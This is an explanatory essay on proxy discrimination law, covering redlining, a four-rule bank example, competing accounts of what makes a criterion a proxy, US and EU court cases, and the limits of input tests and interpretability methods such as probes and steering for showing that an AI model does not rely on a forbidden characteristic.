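# What proxy discrimination law teaches about detecting forbidden reasoning in AI

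## What does it mean to decide by proxy, and why is it hard to rule out?

Proxy discrimination uses a stand-in for a forbidden characteristic. For example, a lender who may not sort applicants by race might sort them by address and arrive at much the same division. American and European lawyers have spent decades working out how to recognise the practice and what counts as proof of it. Researchers who study artificial intelligence now face a similar problem when developers want a model to disregard a fact that it could work out from plenty of other information. They have to establish whether the model's answer depended on that fact.

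Redlining, the standard historical example, means denying people credit because of where they live, even if they personally qualify. According to Federal Reserve History's *Redlining*, private mortgage lenders widely redlined city neighbourhoods, particularly Black ones, and the practice did not begin with government. But the Federal Housing Administration, which insured mortgages, built it into national policy from 1934 until the 1960s. The agency was supposed to insure "economically sound" loans. Its staff reasoned that property values might fall over a loan's 15 to 20 years wherever Black people lived or might come to live, so no loan there could be sound. The agency's 1938 underwriting manual warned of the "infiltration of inharmonious racial groups" and recommended restrictive covenants, clauses that barred people of other races from living in a property. The agency's criteria also mattered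 to private banks, because federal regulations encouraged them to hold insured loans. Banks originated roughly half of the mortgages the agency insured between 1935 and 1941.

Under this system, a Black family with a good income could lose a loan because of its address, without anybody at the bank writing down the family's race. A white applicant on the same street could lose it too. The Federal Reserve's present definition of redlining allows for this because it is based on the race of the people who live in the area. The agency put its racial reasons in a manual, which gives historians of redlining evidence that people who audit AI models usually lack. Without the manual, historians would have only the addresses, the refusals, and the lender's assurance that the neighbourhoods were poor risks.

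### What the law forbids

A forbidden consideration is a fact that a decision-maker may not rely on, whether or not it predicts the outcome. For example, a lender could not base loan decisions on race even if it had statistics showing that race predicted default. A protected characteristic is a forbidden consideration that the law names, such as race, sex, religion or age.

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, which means harming a protected group through a neutral practice without sufficient justification. The rough European equivalents are direct and indirect discrimination. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth et al., 2024) explains that disparate treatment in the US requires intent or an explicit classification by the characteristic, while direct discrimination in EU law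 doesn't require intent. The distinction also affects which defenses are available. The paper gives the example of a ride-hailing company whose face-recognition system makes more errors for some populations. The company can answer a claim of indirect discrimination by arguing that it has no other feasible way to keep passengers safe, but it can almost never use that argument against a claim of direct discrimination.

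A lender's use of a proxy can be disparate treatment or disparate impact depending on the lender's reason for using it, even though the list of refusals might be the same in both cases. If a bank refuses loans in certain zip codes because they track race, it is using the address to lend by race. If it refuses them because the houses there flood, and the refusals happen to fall mostly on Black applicants, the case is one of disparate impact and the bank can try to justify its policy.

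Two federal statutes cover home loans in the United States. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 applies to the sale, rental and financing of dwellings and to other housing-related activities. HUD (2026), the federal housing department, lists the act's protected characteristics as race, color, religion, sex, disability, familial status and national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 applies to every aspect of a credit transaction, whatever the money is for. According to *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the act at first covered only sex and marital status, and in 1976 Congress added race, color, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance, and the good-faith exercise of consumer-credit rights.

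That same rule withdrew the Bureau's recognition of disparate impact in credit, and HUD has proposed removing its own disparate impact regulations for housing. Under the Bureau's rule, a creditor still breaks the law by using neutral criteria as proxies with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging people based on a protected characteristic. Unequal results alone are therefore not enough to show a violation of the federal credit rules, and much now depends on whether a criterion was a proxy.

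### A bank with four rules

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, use an imaginary bank to pull apart cases that look alike from outside. Put some numbers on it. The bank has 400 applicants, 100 in each of four zip codes. Everyone in w1 and w2 is white and everyone in b1 and b2 is Black. In each zip code half of the applicants have a high interest in getting a loan. The other half have a low interest, which means that they would probably turn an offer down. The bank could then lend by any of these rules:

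| Rule | Whom the bank approves | White applicants approved (of 200) | Black applicants approved (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | White applicants | 200 | 0 |
| Inferred | Everyone in w1 and w2 | 200 | 0 |
| Unrelated | Everyone in w1 and b1 | 100 | 100 |
| Masked | High-interest applicants in w1 and w2, low-interest applicants in b1 and b2 | 100 | 100 |

The same 200 people get loans under the explicit rule and the inferred rule. Deleting the race field from the application form would stop the explicit rule but not the inferred rule, which is a small-scale form of redlining.

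Under the unrelated rule, the bank again decides by zip code, and it could have worked out each applicant's race from the zip code. But w1 and b1 might be the suburbs, and knowing only that someone lives in one or the other gives no information about the person's race. Datta and colleagues insist that a sensible definition must allow this rule. Associations between features are so common that banning the use of anything associated with race would be too restrictive to enforce.

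Under the masked rule, the bank separates white zip codes from Black ones, then approves the white applicants with high interest in a loan and the Black applicants with low interest, who will probably decline the offer. (Datta and colleagues describe the bank as lending to the white population and also to people with low interest, but the totals match only if it turns away low-interest white applicants, as it does in the table.) Moving an applicant from w1 to b1, with nothing else changed, reverses the decision. That holds for all 400 people, yet the approval rate for each race is 50 per cent.

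Splitting the figures by interest would reveal the discrimination immediately, because among those who want a loan, the bank approves all 100 white applicants and none of the 100 Black ones. This split is easy to think of when there are only two features. A real credit model may have hundreds, and the investigator does not know in advance which of them the bank has used to make the overall figures balance.

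### Capacity and use

People use "proxy" in two senses and often confuse them. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, contrasts "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending", which describes a correlation in the world, with "The credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race", which describes what a particular model does. Proxy capacity is how well someone could recover the forbidden consideration from the proxy, and proxy use is how far the proxy affects the decision. Both come in degrees, and Datta and colleagues proposed a numerical measure for each in 2017. In Tschantz's view, anything called a proxy must at least have capacity, and "discrimination" generally requires use as well.

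A protected characteristic can be predictable from a model's data without the model using it. Weerts and colleagues give the example of face recognition. A modern algorithm could probably predict skin colour from a data set of photographs, but it does not follow that every system built on those photographs uses skin colour in a way that harms anyone. Weerts and colleagues use this distinction between what can be predicted from the data and what the system uses to separate direct discrimination by proxy from indirect discrimination.

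A system can also leave a capacity unused in two different ways. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) begin their companion paper on privacy, *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, with the American retailer Target, which predicted from customers' shopping histories which of them were pregnant and marketed baby products to them. Nobody can guarantee that a company with that much data is unable to make the inference, but they argue that we can ask its systems to "simulate ignorance" of pregnancy. A system does this if it never draws the inference, or if it draws the inference but the result has no effect on what it decides. The second possibility is a problem for anyone who examines AI models, because finding the forbidden fact inside a model does not prove that the model relies on it.

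Under the bank's unrelated rule, zip code tracks race perfectly and the bank uses zip code, yet the bank does not rely on race. The test should therefore ask whether a single quantity both tracks race and decides the outcome. Under the unrelated rule, the deciding quantity is "lives in w1 or b1", which has no capacity for race. Under the masked rule, the bank computes "lives in w1 or w2" on the way to its decision, and that quantity has full capacity for race and settles the outcome for every applicant. This is why a proxy can be either a permitted feature or something the decision-maker computes from permitted features.

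Capacity and use together do not always amount to wrongdoing. Tschantz imagines a model that predicts sickle cell anaemia from a genetic test for the allele that causes it. The allele is associated with race and the model uses it, but it would be odd to say the model uses the test as a proxy for race, because the allele has much more to do with the disease. Datta and colleagues leave such cases to a human expert, who decides which of the instances of proxy use found by their method are unacceptable. They note, for instance, that US law does not treat hairstyle as a proxy even where it correlates strongly with race, because people choose it.

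### Looking inside a model

So far we have assumed that someone can read the bank's rule. Suppose instead that the bank makes its decisions with a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from a very large number of numerical settings that a training procedure has adjusted on past examples. The program contains no line that reads "lives in w1 or w2". Interpretability researchers try to work out what such a network computes, and they use a few specialised terms.

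Activations are the numbers a network computes at an intermediate layer for a given input. An applicant's file goes in as numbers, each layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's, and the last layer outputs a decision. A language model works the same way on text, with thousands of activations per layer for each word or word fragment.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a concept from those activations. To look for race in the bank's network, they would record the activations at one layer for applicants whose race they know, train the probe on some of these applicants and test it on the rest. High accuracy shows that the layer contains information about race that the network could use, but not whether it does. A network that followed the unrelated rule might well carry the zip code through its early layers. A probe trained on those layers would easily recover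 race, even though no decision depended on it.

Researchers use steering to try to find out whether a model uses a concept in its decisions. They add a vector, a list of numbers with one for each activation in a layer, to that layer's activations to strengthen or weaken the concept, then see whether the output changes. They often compute the vector by subtracting the average activations for one group from the average for another. If strengthening "white" changes who gets a loan, something the vector represents affects the decision, but it may not be race alone. In a segregated city, the same vector will probably also carry some information about income.

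In concept erasure, researchers edit a model's activations to try to remove a concept, then check whether the model's decisions change. Some erasure techniques guarantee only that a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, will do no better than guessing at the concept. A more flexible probe may still detect it.

### Why "it did not" is harder to show than "it did"

Investigators can examine lenders and AI models in much the same ways. An input test checks which information the decision-maker had. An outcome test compares decisions across groups. A matched-pair test compares decisions on two cases that differ only in a sign of the forbidden consideration, such as two applications that are identical except for the name. Investigators can also ask for reasons, which a loan officer gives in a letter and a language model gives in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes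 before its answer. A mechanism test examines the computation that led from inputs to decision. For neural networks, the methods include probes, steering and concept erasure.

A single piece of evidence can prove reliance, whatever else is in the bank's files. An investigator who has the masked rule on paper can point to the step that separates w1 and w2 from b1 and b2, and show that reversing the result of that step reverses the decisions.

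To prove non-reliance is to prove a claim about everything the system computes, and a clean test result usually has more than one explanation. The bank passes an input test whether it follows the unrelated, inferred or masked rule, because none of them needs a race field. An outcome test catches the inferred rule, but it returns the same 100 and 100 for the unrelated rule, which is innocent, and the masked rule, under which every decision depends on race.

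A great many features could also be proxies. Features that reveal little separately can reveal a lot together. Tschantz notes that the language a family speaks at home predicts much better whether its members are immigrants once one knows the country. A feature's capacity also depends on the population. Tschantz imagines a feature that has no correlation with the protected characteristic worldwide, a strong one in the United States, none in Georgia and a strong one in Atlanta. He asks whether it has enough capacity to count as a proxy in a hiring model that employers use mostly in Atlanta. An auditor who sets a low threshold can go "proxy fishing" and accuse almost any feature, but a high threshold will exclude features whose small effects add up.

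Mechanism tests do better, but they have limits. The detection method in Datta and colleagues' paper checks every sub-expression of a program, and the team proved that it finds every instance of proxy use that meets their definition. A search that finds nothing is therefore about as close to a proof of innocence as one could hope for. However, the investigator must have the program's full text and data that record the protected characteristic, and the operator must not be trying to evade detection. Because the method checks one expression at a time, it can also miss many weak proxies that together have a strong influence. The guarantee covers only proxy use as the team defines it, and they acknowledge that their definition doesn't include every type of indirect discrimination.

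Weerts and colleagues reach a similar position from the legal side. They offer capacity and use as a way for claimants and developers to spot warning signs, but decline to make them a test that could show a model is free of risk. European courts have been inconsistent about which criteria are inherently discriminatory, and may yet recognise forms of direct discrimination that no one has defined. A model could therefore pass a check of capacity and use, and a court could still find that it discriminates directly.

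## When does a neutral criterion count as a proxy for a forbidden one?

Lawyers and philosophers disagree about how a neutral criterion must be connected to race or sex to count as a proxy. Correlation alone can't be enough, as we saw with the bank's unrelated rule. The legal theorist Hellman (2025) sorts the existing answers into three families in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*. On an intentional account, whether a criterion is a proxy depends on why the decision-maker chose it. On a statistical account, it depends on why the criterion predicts what the decision-maker cares about. On a historical account, it depends on how the criterion came to pick out the people it does.

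Three of the cases in Hellman's paper show where these accounts differ. In one, the law bars an insurer from using genetic information, but its pricing algorithm considers whether a customer belongs to a Facebook support group for people with a particular genetic disease. In another, which Hellman calls unintentional redlining, a bank trains an algorithm on data without racial labels. The algorithm uses zip codes to predict repayment, and the bank refuses a disproportionate number of Black and Latino borrowers. In the third, a real case, Massachusetts gave veterans a lifetime preference for state civil service jobs when 97.7 per cent of veterans were men.

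Many people would say that the support group and the zip code are both proxies, but would be less sure about the veterans. None of the accounts easily yields all three judgments.

### Choosing a criterion in order to reach a group

A clear American example is the exemption Oklahoma attached to its 1910 literacy test for voters. It covered anyone who had the right to vote on 1 January 1866, and their descendants. Few Black Americans could vote before 1870, when the Fifteenth Amendment barred states from denying the vote because of race. The exemption did not mention race, but the Supreme Court struck it down in *Guinn v. United States* (1915). Chief Justice Edward White did not need a record of the drafters' discussions, because he could find no reason for choosing a date before the amendment except to get around it.

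In *Gomillion v. Lightfoot* (1960), the criterion was a city boundary. Alabama's legislature had changed Tuskegee from a square into what the Court called an "uncouth twenty-eight-sided figure". According to the residents who sued, the new boundary excluded all but four or five of the city's 400 Black voters and no white voters. The Court held that the change would violate the Fifteenth Amendment if the residents could prove these facts. Justice Felix Frankfurter thought the numbers came close to a mathematical demonstration of the legislature's purpose.

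Few criteria divide people that neatly, so courts usually need other evidence of purpose. In *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), a Chicago suburb had refused to rezone land for racially integrated housing for people on low and moderate incomes. The Supreme Court listed the circumstances from which a judge may infer a discriminatory purpose:

- how much more heavily the decision falls on one race than another
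- the historical background, particularly any earlier official acts with a discriminatory purpose
- the sequence of events that led up to the decision
- departures from the usual procedure, or from the considerations that usually carry weight
- the legislative or administrative record, including what members said at the time

The developer lost the constitutional claim. The land had long been zoned for single-family homes, and the village had followed its normal procedures. An investigator could calculate only the first item on the list from a table of decisions. The others require minutes, correspondence and testimony, or a document like the Federal Housing Administration's underwriting manual.

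The Massachusetts preference reached the Supreme Court in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Helen Feeney, a state employee, had the second-highest score on the exam for one post, but the preference moved her to sixth, behind five male veterans. The legislators must have known that a preference for veterans would mostly help men. The Court held that this knowledge did not matter unless they had adopted the preference "because of" its effect on women, not merely "in spite of" it. The justices also pointed out that the preference put the many men who had not served at a disadvantage, which made it hard to see the law as a disguised preference for men.

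The Court drew a similar line for age in *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993). The company fired Walter Biggins, who was 62, a few weeks before he would have completed the ten years of service that entitled him to a pension. Older workers tend to have longer service, but an employer can consider years of service while ignoring age, since a young worker may have been at the firm longer than a newly hired 60-year-old. The Court held that firing someone to avoid paying a pension could break pension law without being age discrimination. It left open whether it would be age discrimination to target workers with a certain pension status on the assumption that they are likely to be old. An employer who did that would apply the same criterion and fire the same workers, but for a different reason.

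On the intentional account, then, veteran status was not a proxy for sex. Neither the insurer nor the bank in Hellman's examples used a proxy either, since nobody at either company set out to reach the forbidden group. Hellman points out that machine learning would involve almost no proxies on this view, unless a person deliberately told a system to use a neutral trait to exclude people. The bank's inferred rule, which approves everyone in w1 and w2, would be a proxy for race if a manager wrote it in order to lend to white people, but not if a training procedure arrived at it while minimising defaults, even though the same 200 people would get loans.

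Hellman says one could avoid this result by arguing that some of what a machine learning system does is enough like acting for a reason to be treated the same way, but she leaves that question open. It matters a lot to people who audit AI models, because they are often less worried about what the developer intended than about what the model does with information the developer never thought about.

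It is also unsettled whether intention alone makes a criterion a proxy. Suppose a university tries to admit more Black and Latino students by favoring applicants whose parents did not attend college. A July 2025 memorandum from the US Attorney General, Pam Bondi, applies the same test of intention as the 2026 federal credit rule, and would apparently make this preference an unlawful proxy. Hellman thinks the preference is not a proxy in the sense that matters, and constitutional lawyers are still arguing about it.

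### Predicting through the forbidden trait

A statistical account of proxy discrimination doesn't require intent. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, treat it as a special case of disparate impact, in which a neutral practice harms a protected group and its usefulness to the decision-maker derives, "at least in part", from the fact that it harms the group. A lender who wants to keep out Black borrowers meets this condition. A company that only wants accurate predictions can also meet it if the forbidden trait helps to predict the outcome and the company's other data can't supply the same information more directly.

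The support group example comes from them, and they suggest testing whether a suspected proxy still predicts anything once the forbidden trait is added to the model. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, of whom 100 carry a harmful gene. Half of the carriers will make a claim, compared with one in ten of everyone else. The support group has 50 members, made up of 40 carriers and 10 relatives who are not carriers. The insurer can expect 21 claims from the members, a rate of 42 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent among the other 950 customers. Membership therefore predicts claims when the model leaves out the gene. But among carriers, members and non-members claim at the same rate, and the same is true among non-carriers. Membership adds nothing once the insurer knows who has the gene, so all of its predictive value came from genetics.

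A feature can be a proxy for one characteristic but not for another that it also correlates with. In Prince and Schwarcz's version of the example, the Facebook group campaigns to give African Americans better access to tests for BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of certain cancers. An insurer that charges members more will disproportionately harm Black customers. But if membership would predict claims just as well in a model that controlled for race, the insurer is using it as a proxy for genes, and the effect on Black customers is a coincidence.

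Hellman objects that unintentional redlining does not fit this account. Zip codes correlate with wealth and income as well as with race, so they would still predict repayment to a significant degree in a model that controlled for race. Her objection assumes, as does her description of the theory, that a proxy must get its predictive power *only* from the forbidden trait. Prince and Schwarcz's wording is weaker, "at least in part", so a zip code could still count as a proxy if some of its predictive power came from race.

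Suppose the default rates in the bank's four zip codes, with 100 applicants in each, are 4 per cent in w1, 8 per cent in w2, 8 per cent in b1 and 16 per cent in b2. Zip code predicts default even within each racial group (4 against 8 among white applicants, 8 against 16 among Black applicants). Its predictive power therefore doesn't all come from race, and on Hellman's reading it isn't a proxy. But white applicants overall default at 6 per cent and Black applicants at 12, so some of what the bank learns from a zip code is what it would learn from race, and on the weaker wording zip code could be a proxy.

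Suppose also that income explains all of these differences. Incomes are high in w1, middling in w2 and b1, and low in b2. Race and zip code are then useful to the bank only if it doesn't record income. So to decide whether zip code is a proxy under Prince and Schwarcz's definition, an auditor has to study what else the bank knows about its applicants, as well as zip codes and race.

The veterans' preference is an awkward case for any account of proxies built around prediction, because Massachusetts wanted to reward military service, not predict anything. Veteran status served that purpose whatever the veterans' sex, so it would not be a proxy for sex under Prince and Schwarcz's definition.

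### Following the criterion back to past discrimination

The philosopher Gabrielle Johnson, whose work Hellman discusses, thinks the emphasis on correlation is a mistake. In Johnson's view, a feature is a proxy when discrimination against the protected group ultimately caused it to pick out the people it does, even if the feature and the group are no longer correlated. Suppose a lender still avoids streets that a government office marked as unsafe in the 1930s because Black families lived there, though people of every race have since moved in. Race no longer predicts who lives on those streets, but past discrimination explains why the lender avoids them, so on Johnson's account the street could still be a proxy for race. Hellman had earlier proposed, and then criticised, a more moderate version that requires both a present correlation and a history of injustice that explains it.

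The historical account easily covers unintentional redlining, since decades of discrimination help explain where Black Americans live. But it doesn't cover the support group, because people with a genetic disease and their families would probably seek each other out even in a society that had always treated them well.

Johnson's account would also seem to reverse the result in *Feeney*. The armed forces excluded women from most positions, and until 1967 federal law capped women at 2 per cent of military personnel. That discrimination is why a preference for veterans benefited so few women. The Massachusetts legislature had not caused the exclusion, but Johnson's account does not require the later decision-maker to be the one who discriminated.

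| Case | Intentional account | Statistical account | Historical account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic support group | Not a proxy | Proxy | Not a proxy |
| Unintentional redlining | Not a proxy | Not a proxy if the predictive power must come only from race; possibly one if part is enough | Proxy |
| Veterans' preference | Not a proxy, as the Supreme Court held | Not a proxy | Probably a proxy |

A historical account may also include too much. Hellman notes that it makes income a proxy for race, because past discrimination helps explain who earns what. Lenders can hardly assess a loan without looking at income. If income is a proxy, either most lending is suspect or "proxy" no longer picks out criteria that a regulator would want to forbid.

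### Asking how closely the criterion fits the group

Judges sometimes avoid choosing between these theories by asking how closely the group selected by the criterion matches the protected group. Hawaii allowed only "Hawaiians" to vote for the trustees of a state agency, and defined them as descendants of the people who lived on the islands in 1778. In *Rice v. Cayetano* (2000) the Supreme Court held that this violated the Fifteenth Amendment. "Ancestry can be a proxy for race," Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote. "It is that proxy here." The state had argued that the definition was not racial because it excluded Polynesians whose ancestors had arrived later. Kennedy replied that a class based on ancestry does not become race-neutral just because it excludes some members of the race. He also relied on evidence of purpose, including the legislature's replacement of "races" with "peoples" during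 drafting, which it had described as a technical change.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, stated this idea in general terms in *Pacific Shores Properties v. City of Newport Beach* (2013). The Californian city had restricted group homes in residential areas, and the operators who sued said it aimed to drive out homes for recovering alcoholics and drug users. The court described proxy discrimination as a form of facial discrimination, meaning discrimination in the terms of the rule itself. It occurs when a criterion is so closely associated with a group that using it is, in effect, using membership of the group. The court's example was a rule against people with gray hair, which counts as a rule about age because gray hair is so closely associated with age.

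In *Schmitt v. Kaiser Foundation Health Plan of Washington* (2020), the same court considered a much looser fit. A health plan excluded treatment for hearing loss except for cochlear implants, and two women with hearing disabilities argued that this discriminated against disabled people. The exclusion affected many people whose hearing loss was not a disability, and it spared some people with severe disabilities because the plan covered the implants they needed. The court held that the complaint did not contain enough facts to show a close fit, but it let the women amend it.

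Two proportions matter in cases like this: the share of the affected people who belong to the group, and the share of the group that the criterion affects. In Tuskegee both were close to 100 per cent. In *Feeney*, almost everyone who benefited from the preference was a man, but only about a quarter of the state's population were veterans, so something like half of its men did not benefit. The Ninth Circuit has not set a minimum for either figure.

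Pregnancy is the clearest case in which the two proportions diverge, and American and European judges have treated it differently. Courts have treated everyone whom an employer rejects for being pregnant as a woman, but most women are not pregnant at any given time. In *Geduldig v. Aiello* (1974), the US Supreme Court upheld a California disability insurance scheme that did not cover normal pregnancy. The Court reasoned that the scheme divided people into pregnant women and everyone else, and that the second group included both sexes. Congress later overrode this approach for employment.

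The European Court of Justice took the opposite view in *Dekker* (1990). A Dutch training centre wanted to hire Elisabeth Dekker but turned her down because she was pregnant and its insurer would not reimburse it for her benefits during maternity leave. The court held that the refusal was direct sex discrimination because only women can be refused a job for being pregnant. It didn't matter that the centre had a financial motive, or that no men had applied for the post.

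European lawyers describe a criterion like pregnancy as inextricably or inseparably linked to the protected characteristic. In the British case of *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the link came from the definition of state pension age, which was 60 for women and 65 for men. The council let people of pensionable age swim for free. Peter James and his wife were both 61, so she swam for free and he paid 75 pence. The House of Lords held by three to two that this was direct discrimination. The council had only wanted to help pensioners, but the majority considered its motive irrelevant.

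Overall, having reached pensionable age is a poor match for sex, because many men are over 65. But the criterion separates people between 60 and 64 exactly by sex, because Parliament had written sex into the definition. This helps explain why the case came out differently from *Hazen Paper*, where the pension depended on years of service. The American justices expressly left open the case of a pension that vests because of the worker's age. Weerts and colleagues call the European category inherent direct discrimination, and their checks of capacity and use are meant to flag it.

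### When no single feature defines the group

The European test is harder to apply to ethnic origin than to sex, because no single fact is exclusive to members of an ethnic group in the way that pregnancy is exclusive to women. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had placed its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district of Dupnitsa, but at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. The company blamed tampering. Anelia Nikolova, a shopkeeper who couldn't read her meter, complained of ethnic discrimination. The Court of Justice held that the practice would be direct discrimination if the company had adopted or kept it for reasons connected with the ethnic origin of most of the residents. It assumed that Nikolova was not Roma, but held that she could still rely on this because she suffered the same treatment. It left the Bulgarian court to decide whether the company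 had such reasons, but pointed to relevant evidence, such as the company's apparent belief that Roma people did most of the tampering.

Two years later, in *Jyske Finans* (2017), the same court rejected a claim that looks stronger. A Danish lender asked Ismar Huskic, a Danish citizen born in Bosnia, for extra proof of identity before it would finance a car. It did not ask his partner, who was born in Denmark. The lender required this proof from customers whose driving licence listed a birthplace outside the EU and a few neighbouring countries. The court found neither direct nor indirect discrimination, because ethnic origin depends on several factors and country of birth alone does not determine it.

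The court then had to consider a criterion between the two in a dispute over Danish public housing. Danish law requires housing associations to reduce the share of public family housing in "transformation areas". An area qualifies if it has certain social and economic problems and if, for five years, more than half of its residents have been "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants". According to the legal blog EU Law Analysis (2026), tenants from Slagelse challenged the termination of their leases, and tenants from Copenhagen challenged the ministry's approval of a development plan. The High Court of Eastern Denmark asked the EU court whether the law discriminated directly or indirectly. The EU's Advocate General, Tamara Ćapeta, who gives the court a non-binding opinion, thought the law discriminated directly. People from "non-Western" countries have many ethnic origins,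 but in her view the legislature had grouped them together based on the belief that they lacked the characteristics of "Westerners".

The judges did not go that far. *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, sets out the court's guidance for the Danish judges. As in *Jyske Finans*, nationality or country of birth is not enough on its own, but a criterion can be "directly or inseparably linked" to ethnic origin even if it covers several ethnic groups. This matters because the Danish definition of "non-Western" includes every country outside a short list of mostly European and English-speaking ones, so it groups Japan with Somalia. The court also allowed the Danish judges to consider the documents that preceded the law, which brings evidence of purpose back into a test that is supposed to work without it.

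According to the ruling, reproduced in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-417/23 / Judgment* (2025), the law discriminates directly if it was adopted on the basis of the ethnic origin of most residents in the areas concerned, and if all the residents fare worse than people in comparable areas below the 50 per cent threshold. The relevant comparison is therefore between two neighbourhoods with similar unemployment, crime, education or income, only one of which has a non-Western majority. Tenants in the transformation area, including ethnically Danish ones, appear to run a higher risk of losing their homes, much as a white applicant on a redlined street could be refused a loan.

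In November 2026 Denmark's Supreme Court applied discrimination law to another estate, Nøjsomhed in Helsingør, where a housing association had told the tenants of seven stairwells to move. Jyllands-Posten's *Højesteret* (2026) reports that the court found no direct discrimination and nothing in the case to support a finding of indirect discrimination. The tenants' lawyer, Eddie Khawaja, complained that the judges had read the law without listening to his argument about the reality. The Advocate General and the Supreme Court thus disagreed about evictions under the same statutory phrase, even though the criterion was written in the law. An auditor of a neural network has to find the criterion before facing the same disagreement.

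### Is "proxy" a description or an instruction?

Hellman thinks all three accounts are acceptable as descriptions, because people use the word "proxy" in all three ways and no independent fact shows which is right. But people who ask whether zip code is a proxy for race want to know whether a court, or anyone else making a judgment, should treat a decision based on zip code as though it were based on race. Calling a criterion a proxy in this sense means saying how it ought to be handled. The decision-maker must then meet the higher standard of justification that applies to race itself, and may occasionally succeed, so using a proxy is not automatically wrong.

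Hellman compares proxies in discrimination to voting by proxy. If Sarah can't attend a meeting of her club, she signs a form and Paul votes for her. Paul is her proxy because she chose him, whether or not his opinions correlate with hers. Her choice counts because voting is supposed to express a member's own will. If the rules let the club's president choose who votes in Sarah's place, they might call that person a proxy, but the arrangement would defeat the purpose of voting. Hellman concludes that what makes something a proxy depends on what the practice is for, and that a theory of proxies for discrimination needs a theory of discrimination.

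Such a theory has to answer two questions. The first is what it means to treat someone worse "because of" race. Suppose Jack sincerely rejects race as a factor in hiring, but unconsciously sees Jamal, who is Black, as less qualified than Jane, who is white, and hires Jane. Race caused his decision but was not his reason for it. People who think discrimination is about reasons will accept only the intentional account of proxies, while those who think it is about causes could accept any of the three. The second question, on which philosophers disagree even more, is why the law protects race and sex but not, for example, the first letter of a surname.

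Hellman argues that a neutral trait is a proxy if it is causally connected to a protected trait and using it conveys a similar message to using the protected trait itself. The second condition follows from her view that the law protects certain traits because treating people differently on those grounds is more likely to demean them. She applies this test to a hiring system that marked down graduates of Wellesley and Smith, two women's colleges. Most people know what Wellesley is, so excluding its graduates conveys much the same message as excluding women, and the criterion is a proxy whether or not anyone intended the result. The preference for first-generation students is not a proxy, because it does not demean anybody in the way that a racial classification might. She considers unintentional redlining an intermediate case but a plausible proxy, because the public associates lending by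 neighbourhood with race.

How this would apply to a quantity that a program computes internally is less clear. Nobody outside the bank sees the masked rule's intermediate result, "lives in w1 or w2", so it is hard to say what message it conveys. One could argue that it inherits the meaning of a racial classification because it divides the applicants exactly by race, but that argument depends mostly on how closely the result matches race.

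Johnson holds that whether a feature is a proxy is a factual question that should be settled before anyone decides what to do about it. She uses moral intuitions only as evidence. She reasons that if a case feels morally dubious, the feature probably has some substantial connection to the protected group, which a good theory should identify. Hellman replies that this method can't rule out that Johnson's theory is tracking which features we think deserve the same treatment as race.

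One advantage of Johnson's view is that if whether a model used a proxy is a question of fact, two investigators with different politics can agree that it did and still disagree about whether it should have. On Hellman's view, they might agree about every number in the bank's files and still disagree about whether zip code was a proxy. But Hellman's view is closer to how judges use the word. When the Ninth Circuit held that a rule against gray hair would in effect be a rule against age, it was deciding how to treat the rule, and a measured correlation between hair color and age could only inform that decision.

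### Choosing an account before a measurement

Programmers who want to strip racial proxies out of their data must first decide what counts as one. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the *California Law Review*, argues that every proposed solution assumes something about how race and the proxy are related, and that these assumptions can have far-reaching consequences for how people develop and regulate machine learning.

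To decide whether the bank's inferred rule uses a proxy for race, an auditor would need different evidence under each account. On the intentional account, the auditor needs emails, design documents and interviews with whoever approved the rule, but doesn't need to run the model. Prince and Schwarcz's test requires each applicant's race, the repayment records and the bank's other data, so that the auditor can see what zip code still predicts when race is in the model. To apply Johnson's account, the auditor would study the history of the four neighbourhoods, and studying the model's activations could not replace this. A test of fit needs only a count of residents by race in each zip code and a decision about how closely zip code must track race to count as a proxy.

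These investigations can give different answers about the same rule, and the auditor would have no technical grounds for choosing among them. An auditor who starts with whatever data is available will probably measure correlations, and so adopt a statistical account without defending it. The choice also affects what a clean result means. Finding no sign that anybody at the bank intended to lend by race clears the bank under the rule in *Feeney*, but leaves open whether the model predicts repayment by inferring which applicants are Black.

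## Is it enough to keep the forbidden information out of the inputs?

The most obvious way to stop a bank from lending by race is to hide each applicant's race from whoever decides. Some orchestras audition musicians behind a screen for similar reasons. In an input test, an auditor checks whether the information the decision-maker received included the forbidden consideration.

The test works better for programs than for people. A loan officer who meets an applicant will usually notice the applicant's race, and nobody can prove afterwards that it made no difference. With a program, an auditor can read the list of inputs and confirm that race isn't on it before the bank makes any loans. This check is easy because the auditor doesn't need to understand how the model works, and the bank doesn't need to record anyone's race.

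But our bank could pass this test and still lend by the inferred rule. Most proposals for input tests therefore try to exclude proxies too, which requires someone to decide which inputs are proxies.

### HUD's attempt to clear models by their inputs

The US housing department tried to turn an input test into a legal defence. HUD (2019) proposed that a lender, landlord or insurer could defeat a disparate impact claim about a model in any of these ways:

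- listing the inputs, showing that none of them was a substitute for a protected characteristic, and showing that the model predicted risk or served another valid objective
- showing that a recognised third party was responsible for creating or maintaining the model
- showing that a neutral third party had analysed the model and reached much the same conclusions about its inputs and its accuracy

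Companies had asked for a safe harbour, and HUD thought models could help extend credit to underserved communities. HUD expected defendants to take a model apart "piece-by-piece" and show that no factor in it could have caused the disparity. A plaintiff could answer by showing that one factor was correlated with a protected class. But almost any useful fact about a borrower is somewhat correlated with race, so the defence would either protect hardly anyone or depend on how much correlation a court was willing to overlook.

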